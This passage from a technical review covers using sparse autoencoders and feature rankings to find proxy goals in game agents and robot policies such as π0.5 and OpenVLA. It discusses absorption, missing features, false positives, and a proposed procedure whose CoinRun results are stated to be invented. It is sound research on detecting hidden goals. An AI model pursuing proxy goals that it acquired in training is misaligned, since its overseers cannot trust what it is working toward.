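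To choose the features, they ranked them by how much their activity differed between the two situations. They added features from the top of the list until the set had at least 75% of the effect of patching the whole activation, then dropped any that the set could do without. If $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{set}}$ are the shifts in the arm's predicted end point caused by the full patch and by the chosen features, the share in the last column is

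$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{set}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{patch}}}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{patch}}\rVert^2}.$$

The single feature in layer 23 moves the arm most efficiently, but it encodes a position. The features in layer 3 are better candidates for representing the robot's target, because the researchers chose them with the objects in one arrangement and tested them with the objects swapped. Features that only meant "reach left" would have sent the arm to the wrong object.

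Editing the layer 3 features also changed what the robot did over whole episodes. In 60 trials with new positions, the robot went for the object it had not been told to pick up in 88.3% of trials and put it in a basket in 75.0%. An alternative dictionary, in which each feature has three coordinates instead of one, raised these figures to 100% and 93.3%. The same edit led to different movements depending on where the object was, as the working definition requires.

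However, the target in these experiments came from the instruction, so the researchers could change it by changing one word. A proxy goal that an agent acquired in training may be present in both halves of every pair, in which case the feature behind it would never appear in the ranking.

### A maze agent with four targets

One study used the game Heist, in which an agent has several targets in turn. The agent moves through a maze and collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on the game for about 800 million steps.

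They then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put one of the four objects in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. A key has no use without locks, so the blue key is a proxy goal here, like the surplus keys in Koch and colleagues' game of keys and chests.

To see how the network represents its target, the researchers recorded one walk through a T-shaped maze and swapped the object at the end of the arm at every step, leaving everything else the same. The channels that had followed the cheese in the cheese maze responded to all four objects in this network, but at different levels. The activity curves for different objects were nearly parallel over an episode, with an average correlation of 0.956 in one late convolutional layer (3a) and 0.931 in the next (4a).

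If the level of activity encodes the target, shifting it should change where the agent goes. Adding 4.8 to every activation in layer 4a made the agent go for the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key in 52%. The agent could still navigate in both cases.

The researchers traced this to how the network marks places in the maze. Activations are strongly negative where the agent still has something to collect, and they rise towards zero once it has collected the object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a constant therefore makes an early stage of the level resemble a later one, when the green key comes next. This doesn't explain why a negative shift leads to the red key, though the researchers guessed that some kind of wraparound is involved.

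Because the order of the keys never varied in training, "the green key is next" and "one key is done" carry the same information. The shift may therefore have changed the agent's record of its progress rather than a separate representation of its target. This would also complicate the rankings described earlier. Channels that rise with each collected object should correlate strongly with return, since they track how near the agent is to the gem. Zero is a poor baseline for these channels because it makes the level look almost finished.

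An edit that kept activations within their normal range gave a clearer result. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. They then searched for a smaller set of channels by dropping them from the edit one at a time. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to keep the agent out of any chosen arm, and leaving out one of the thirteen could lower the success rate by up to 25%. A different order of elimination might have led to a different set, but a ranking that tests each channel alone could easily have missed their joint effect.

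The thirteen channels kept the agent out of an arm whichever object was in it, so they seem to encode which places are worth visiting rather than which object is there. That is closer to representing a goal than encoding a single move would be, but it falls short of representing the blue key itself.

The researchers also checked whether the channels mixed features for separate objects. They trained sparse autoencoders with four times as many features as channels on layers 3a and 4a, five for each layer. The agent played about as well on the reconstructed activations as on the originals, so the reconstruction error contained little of importance. Yet the dictionaries did not contain a separate feature for each target. Setting a single feature to different strengths at one place in the maze could redirect the agent towards different objects, as with the original channels.

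A ranking with one number per feature might show that such a feature affects the agent's choice, but it can't show which target each strength leads to. Finding that out requires running a separate set of episodes at each strength.

The researchers caution that most of the successful patches to single channels and features needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. These patches show how the later layers respond to extreme inputs, which may differ from how the agent normally chooses its target. The study also covers only one game, and most of its results come from one stage of training.

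### Replaying one task inside another

Grant and colleagues tried a much larger patch on robot policies. They mainly studied π0.5, a policy by the company Physical Intelligence. Its backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a separate *action expert* generates the next 50 actions. They recorded the action expert's activations while the robot did one task. Then they gave the robot a different scene and instruction, and at every step they overwrote the activations in the last two of the expert's 18 layers with the recorded ones.

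Judged by the direction of movement, the robot followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. It completed the task it was facing in only 2.6%. Of the 338 episodes compared by the shape of the whole path, 87.0% were closer to the recorded task, so some episodes began like the recorded task and later drifted away.

The copied activations were far outside the normal range for the new scene, so any disturbance that large might have had the same effect. To test this, the researchers injected random directions of the same size. The robot's movements then resembled the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give, which shows that the content of the recorded activations matters.

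Grant and colleagues also tested what the recorded activations contain. On a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old location and closed on whatever was there, even the wrong block or empty air. They conclude that π0.5 has learned movement programs tied to coordinates in the workspace.

The patch changed the robot's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the policy had been directing the arm to the object or to a fixed location. Almost nothing comes after the last layer except the step that turns activations into movements, so overwriting that layer leaves the current camera image almost no way to affect the arm. The arm would have returned to the old location even if π0.5 had originally used the camera image to find the object. Without the patch, the arm went to the object's new position. Stronger evidence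 for fixed coordinates comes from benchmarks that Grant and colleagues cite, in which moving objects slightly makes such policies fail most of the time.

The results also varied between policies and measures. With GR00T N1.5, the robot followed the recorded task in 57.0% of cases when the researchers compared actions, but in only 6.7% when they compared the speed and direction of its hand.

Another of their experiments is more useful for finding goals because it changes an early layer and lets the rest of the network respond to the scene. In scenes with several possible tasks, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction to π0.5's backbone at the filler positions. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 for the filler alone, 6 for a random direction and 139 for the true instruction.

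The researchers also built the direction from 32 dictionary features in another layer. This version worked in 64 of 150 episodes, compared with 74 for the full direction in that layer. A small part of a dictionary can therefore carry most of the signal that selects a task. But they computed the direction from episodes in the same scene, so the test doesn't show whether the features represent an object or a place.

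### When the autoencoder itself breaks the policy

Whole-episode tests also reveal a problem that reconstruction error can miss. Grant and colleagues trained some of their autoencoders on the average activation over π0.5's 50 action positions. The reconstruction error was at most 5% of the variance, yet the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when it ran on the reconstructed activations. It succeeded in 81.3% of episodes with an autoencoder that treated each position separately.

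For example, suppose 96% of the variance is common to all 50 positions and 4% distinguishes one position from another. An autoencoder that outputs the same average for every position has an error of only 4%, but it loses everything that distinguishes the fiftieth action from the first.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found an even larger mismatch in OpenVLA. In layer 16, the autoencoder accounted for 99.9% of the variance, but replacing the layer's activations with its output lowered the success rate from 68.0% to zero. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens, each selecting one of 256 ranges of movement, so a small error can select the wrong range. In failed attempts the arm typically came almost to a stop, so the camera image no longer changed and nothing prompted the policy to start moving again. With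 the same kind of autoencoder, π0.5, whose actions are continuous, still succeeded in at least 95% of episodes at every layer tested.

Both groups avoided this damage when they removed single features, because they left the error term in place. But in OpenVLA's layer 16, losing the 0.1% of the variance that the dictionary missed stopped the robot, and no ranking of the dictionary's features covers that part.

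### Choosing features by events and by name

Jin and colleagues compared ways of choosing a few features for whole-episode tests. They located the turning points in the arm's path and grouped them into recurring events such as approaching, grasping and releasing an object. They scored every live feature by how closely its activity matched a spike or a step up or down at those events. For comparison, they also ranked features by average activity near events and by average activity over the whole task.

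They took the top five features from each ranking in OpenVLA's last layer and set them to zero one at a time. These are the average changes from a success rate of 68.0%:

| How they chose the features | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sudden change at events | −19.2 |
| High average activity near events | −4.2 |
| High average activity over the task | −4.5 |
| Random live features | +0.7 |

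Choosing features by changes in their activity therefore worked much better than choosing them by high activity, at least in this layer. But the chosen features mattered about as much for other tasks as for the ones whose events were used to choose them, which suggests that they support handling objects in general.

In π0.5, the same test barely separated the rankings. Removing one feature from the backbone never lowered the success rate by more than 2.8 points on average. In the action expert, removing a top feature from any of the three rankings usually brought the success rate close to zero. Success over a whole episode is a coarse measure, since a robot that has lost its goal and a robot that can't control its arm both fail.

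Measuring how high the robot lifted a bowl revealed effects that didn't show up in success rates. Strengthening one action-expert feature by half made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and strengthening another made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher, but the robot succeeded in every trial at those settings. The first feature came from the random sample, not from the rankings.

Ahmed and colleagues, whose method is called MIND, named features before testing them. A feature gets a name such as "arm going down next" only if the description is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, both in the original episodes and in new ones. In OpenVLA, holding a named movement feature at a high strength usually moved the arm as its name described. Other features and random directions raised the share of steps with that movement by at most 8 percentage points. The researchers held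 the features at one and a half times their highest observed strength, so this test also takes the network outside its normal range.

In π0.5, a feature's name can mislead about its effect. When a feature named for movement along the positive x axis was held high, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. A feature more loosely associated with the opposite direction raised the share to 100%, although the robot failed its task every time. Ahmed and colleagues found that the gradient of the action pointed against every direction they tested that predicted the movement, including directions fitted to labelled data. A ranking by correlation would have found the right axis but the wrong sign, whereas a gradient would have given the right sign.

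The researchers also disagree with Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, who concluded that most features of such policies are memorised, meaning they are active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, 2026). This matters for ranking because a memorised feature can have a large effect in one episode without representing a goal the agent pursues elsewhere.

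Swann and colleagues used a classifier to sort features based on statistics of their activity. It classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in two hundred in OpenVLA. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adopts four of these statistics: the share of episodes in which a feature is active, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it is.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low numbers to Swann and colleagues' method. The autoencoder used the average activation over all positions in a frame, and a person looked at the episodes in which each feature was active and then named it. Ahmed and colleagues argue that an autoencoder that processes each position separately finds many general features whose names hold on new episodes. Their criticism of averaging is plausible, because averaging damaged π0.5 in Grant and colleagues' tests.

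But their counts don't show that general features are common in OpenVLA. For each set of tasks, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names in new starting positions. That is at most 59 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, or about one in 280. The true share of general features could be higher, because a feature that matches nothing on the researchers' list of concepts gets no name. In π0.5 they named several thousand features, but the simulated tests used new arrangements of objects within the same tasks, so a feature specific to one task could still pass.

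The two groups also measure different things, since a feature can be active in many episodes without matching a named concept. The proportion may depend as much on the policy's training as on the dictionary. Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, while larger datasets led to more general features.

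## What can every ranking miss, and how can the rankings be combined?

A ranking can only order the features in the dictionary, using the recorded states. If no single feature represents the goal, or if the coin and the end wall appear together in every recorded state, scoring a different output won't help. With thousands of features, some will score highly by chance. Combining several rankings and testing the top candidates on new states reduces these problems, but it can't recover a goal that is missing from the dictionary.

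### Splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder may split one concept across several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". When effects are averaged over many inputs, each feature in such a *feature split* gets only part of the concept's effect, so both rank lower than a single feature would, though a researcher can still recognise them as a pair.

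*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific concept always comes with a more general one, as the word "short" always comes with "starts with S". Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions $s$ and $g$, each of length 1. Two separate features would reconstruct $g + s$ with a strength of 1 each, for a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing along $(g+s)/\sqrt2$ would need a strength of only $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single feature has a lower activity penalty. The general feature then stays off whenever the specific concept is present.

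Chanin and colleagues saw this in artificial data and in Gemma. The feature for words starting with S was inactive on "short". The feature for "short" had only about a fifth of the main feature's cosine similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

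Goals may be especially prone to absorption because they stay relevant through most of an episode, while features for particular situations, such as a ledge ahead, switch on and off. A ledge feature could absorb the goal's direction, and ablating the main goal feature would then have no effect at ledges. A goal that is equally active in every state could even end up in the autoencoder's constant offset, which none of the rankings score. Nobody appears to have looked for either effect in a game agent.

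The features also depend on the random seed set at the start of training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in about 75% of the other runs, but a smaller group of features had a match in almost none. Removing these unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

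The unstable features differed from run to run but lay in much the same subspace each time. A goal in that subspace might therefore appear as a different set of weak features in every dictionary, which is a reason to test similar directions as a group. Knowing the subspace narrows the search only a little, because its effective dimension is about 60% of the whole layer's.

### What the dictionary leaves out

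Some features are missing from the dictionary, so no ranking can include them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them, each with a dictionary of 3,200 features. When some of the known features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

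Averaging a feature's effect over all states can give a rare feature a low score, even if its effect is large when it is active. Averaging only over the states in which the feature is active corrects this, but it doesn't help if the dictionary never learned the feature. A goal that affects behaviour only in unusual situations could be missed for either reason.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language-model activations with some of their parts fixed at or near random values. These autoencoders edited facts in the model about as well as fully trained ones (0.73 against 0.72 on a standard benchmark). A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found the network's own units.

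Whatever the dictionary misses ends up in the SAE error term. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict a large share of this error in language models. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that much of the error consists of linear features the autoencoder hasn't learned. Predictability alone doesn't prove this, because an autoencoder that made every activation 10% too small would leave a perfectly predictable error without any missing features.

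A simple check is to rank the error term along with the features. Its gradient score is $\varepsilon\cdot\nabla F$, which needs no extra passes. Even a small error can matter, since OpenVLA stopped working when it lost 0.1% of one layer's variance.

Dead features, which never activate, leave a dictionary with fewer usable features than its total size suggests. DuPlessie trained deep Q-networks on 20,000 games of Ms. Pacman each, then had each network play 20,000 more to collect a layer's activations for an autoencoder. The autoencoder kept the 50 most active features on each frame. In a sample of 2,500 games, most features were never active, and 17 of the 24 autoencoders had fewer live features than the layer's 512 units.

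Because only 512 features are live and 50 are active per frame, the average live feature is active in almost 10% of frames. DuPlessie expected features to be hard to interpret above about that level. Some features also mix situations. One encouraged the player to move towards a power-up in some frames, and in others discouraged a left turn that would have taken the player away from a ghost it could eat. The autoencoder didn't separate the two situations, although it had more than a thousand dead features it could have used.

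The agents with the highest scores tended to have a moderate number of live features, and DuPlessie suggests that this number may be close to what the game requires. The evidence is weak, because a quadratic curve fitted to the 24 agents explains 33% of the variation in their average scores, which ranged from 358 to 2,411 points ($p = 0.015$).

A feature can also seem dead because the recorded states never activate it. On ordinary CoinRun levels, for example, a feature for a coin in the middle of the level would look dead. DuPlessie isn't worried about mistaking very rare features for dead ones, because they would be too rare to interpret anyway, but in a search for proxy goals they could be the most informative features. It is safer to include changed levels both when training the autoencoder and when counting live features.

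### The wrong layer and the wrong states

In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues could measure absorption only up to layer 17. In later layers, removing a feature at the word's position had little effect, because attention had already copied the first letter to the position where the model answers. A ranking computed at the word's position in those layers would put the first-letter features near the bottom, even though the model uses that information. A quick check is to patch the layer's whole activation at that position. If the output barely changes, the information has probably moved elsewhere.

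In a plain convolutional network, all the information the policy uses passes through the chosen layer, but it may be in an unhelpful form there. By the last layer, for example, a goal may be represented only as "move right at this step".

The choice of states can also hide a goal, even when the states separate the coin from the wall. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Moving the yellow line around the maze couldn't have shown that the agent was following the colour. Similarly, levels that separate the coin from the wall can't show whether a feature represents coins or anything of the same colour.

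### One feature, many effects

Ranking gives each feature a single number, which makes it easy to assume that the feature has a single effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B with three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features. They removed a feature in $n$ contexts where it was active and recorded the change in all of the model's logits each time. They then scaled each change to length 1, giving $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averaged the similarity over all pairs:

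$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k.$$

If $C$ is close to 1, removing the feature changes the logits in the same direction every time. This was rare. Among features selected for recalling which country a city is in, 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 did this, depending on the type of autoencoder. Among features selected for tasks such as copying or looking up a word in the prompt, 3 of 239 did, counting a feature once for each task.

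These features can still matter a lot. In one lookup task, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other random features with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 such sets. A copying feature has to raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next, so its effect on the logits can't have a fixed direction.

Goal features should have the same property. Suppose a coin feature pushes the agent left in 50 states and right in 50 others, with equal and opposite effects on the logits. Then $C$ is about −0.01, compared with 1 for a habit of going right. Keeping only features with consistent effects on the logits would therefore keep the habit and discard the coin feature. Consistency is more useful when the researcher scores moves by their outcomes.

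Effects may be more consistent in game agents, which have a few actions instead of a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Hoang and colleagues also used strict criteria and could not assign a pattern to 159 of the 239 copying and lookup features. They tested one layer of one model.

### Candidates that score highly by chance

Suppose 40 of a dictionary's 4,000 features affect which way an agent goes at a fork. A test that detects 80% of them, with a false-positive rate of 5%, will pass about 32 of the 40 and 198 of the other 3,960, so about 86% of the 230 candidates will be false. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces the false candidates to about 4, but the test will also miss more of the real ones.

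Selecting the top-ranked features also inflates their scores. If the measured effects of the 3,960 useless features vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest will be about 0.18. Measuring that feature again in the same states will give the same result, but its expected effect in new states is zero.

For this reason, researchers select features on one set of data and test them on another. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for testing. An agent's data is better split by level than by frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ahmed and colleagues used a stricter test for OpenVLA, in which a feature's name had to hold both from new starting positions and on a task they had held out entirely. They also limited how much of a feature's activity could come from any one episode. When they applied the same naming rule to random directions,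 shuffled labels or the dictionary of an untrained copy of the policy, no names passed.

An ablation also needs a control, because any large enough edit can disturb a network. If removing a feature moves the activation by 3 units, the simplest control moves it by 3 units in a random direction. This control can be too weak, because a random direction may have little effect on later layers. Removing other features with similar frequency and strength, like those in Hoang and colleagues' experiment, is a stricter control.

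For correlations, statisticians have developed a control called a *knockoff*. This is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to features of Pythia-70M and the sentiment of film reviews. A regression predicted the sentiment from 512 features and their 512 knockoffs, giving each feature a coefficient $\beta_j$ and its knockoff a coefficient $\tilde\beta_j$. The score is

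$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

For a useless feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below $-\tau$ therefore indicates how many useless ones are above $\tau$. For a false-discovery target of 10%, the method chooses the smallest $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{W_j \ge \tau\}} \le 0.1.$$

Enkhbayar's knockoff method kept 129 features, of which about 13 or fewer should be false on average. This guarantee is only approximate because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, while dictionary features are zero most of the time.

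A feature can carry relevant signal and still fail this test, although Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the features carry none. If a coin feature and a wall feature are always active together, their knockoffs will be almost identical to the originals, and the method can't select either. The analysis also started with the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which could exclude a rare goal feature. Enkhbayar acknowledges that passing the test shows an association with the outcome, not necessarily a causal effect.

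### Combining the rankings

The rankings favour and miss different features, so each can help to check the others:

| Ranking | What it favours | What it misses | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the value estimate | Signs of success or danger, time remaining | Goals that only the policy uses | Compute the same feature's effect on the action logits |
| Effect on the action logits | Movements and habits | Goals that favour different moves in different states | Score moves by the outcome they lead to |
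| Correlation with received reward | Moments of success and the scenery around them | Proxy goals, once they no longer earn reward | Compute attribution with one backward pass per state |
| Activation patching | Whatever differs between the two inputs | Anything that is the same in both | Add a pair that differs in another object |

No established method combines the rankings. The procedure below is a proposal based on the evidence, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. The example is a hypothetical CoinRun agent that runs past coins, with a dictionary of 4,000 live features on a layer that the policy and value head share. All the results are invented.

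The researcher first builds levels that give four kinds of view: coin and end wall together, coin alone, wall alone, and neither. The researcher saves a third of the levels for the final tests. The separate views can also reveal redundant features, like the coin and wall features in $\min(1, c + w)$.

Next, the researcher takes the top 50 features from each of the four rankings, which might give 140 candidates after removing duplicates. Averaging the ranks instead would lose information. A feature ranked 1st by action and 3,000th by value would average about 1,500 and rank below one that was 800th by both, although the first feature is far more interesting.

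Disagreements between rankings suggest what a feature might do:

- A high score on value and almost none on action suggests a predictor, such as a feature for scenery near the end of the level.
- A high score on action and almost none on value suggests a movement, or a goal that only the policy has learned.
- A high score on reward alone suggests that the network doesn't use the feature, or that another feature can take its place.

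None of these patterns is enough to discard a feature, because a predictor on its own may affect actions in combination with others.

The researcher then groups candidates whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 or that are nearly always active at the same time. This can miss cases of absorption, since the feature for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction. To catch them, the researcher can fit a linear probe for the suspected goal and add any feature from the whole dictionary that contributes strongly along the probe's direction $p$, measured as strength times alignment, $f_i\,(d_i\cdot p)$. Suppose this leaves 30 groups.

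The next test ablates each group over whole episodes on the unused levels, with the error term left in place. The levels contain forks where one branch leads to the coin and the other to the end wall. Counting collected coins would be a poor measure, because in Armstrong and colleagues' tests even a script that ignored the coin picked it up more than half the time. The unaltered agent takes the branch to the end 90% of the time and dies in 1% of levels. Three of the groups give these results:

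- Removing the end-wall group, which ranked high on value, changes neither number. It looks like a predictor.
- Removing the "go right" group, which ranked high on action, lowers the 90% to 60% but raises deaths to 25%. The agent may simply have lost control of its movement.
- Removing a group of six features, each of them weak alone, lowers the 90% to 55% and raises deaths only to 2%. This is the best candidate.

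Each group also needs control groups of the same size, made from similarly active features. With 20 controls per group, a useless group has a 1 in 21 chance of outscoring them all, so about 1.4 of 30 useless groups would pass by chance. If the researcher runs another 200 controls for each group that passes, the expected number of useless groups that outscore all 220 falls to 30/221, or about 0.14.

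The surviving group might still encode a habit of moving right rather than a goal. The researcher can test this by strengthening the group in levels where the agent must detour left before it can reach the far right. The agent should take the detour more often if the group encodes the goal of reaching the end, but push against the obstacle if it encodes the habit. Mirrored levels, with the end on the left, can then separate a goal of reaching the end from a goal of going as far right as possible. The researcher should try several strengths within the normal range, since the Heist agent's features could point to different targets at different strengths.

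If no group passes, the agent may still have a goal that the dictionary doesn't capture. The researcher can replace the error term with its average and repeat the test at the forks. If that changes the agent's choice without making it clumsy, the next step is to train a better dictionary or try another layer, because reordering the same 4,000 features won't find what is missing.
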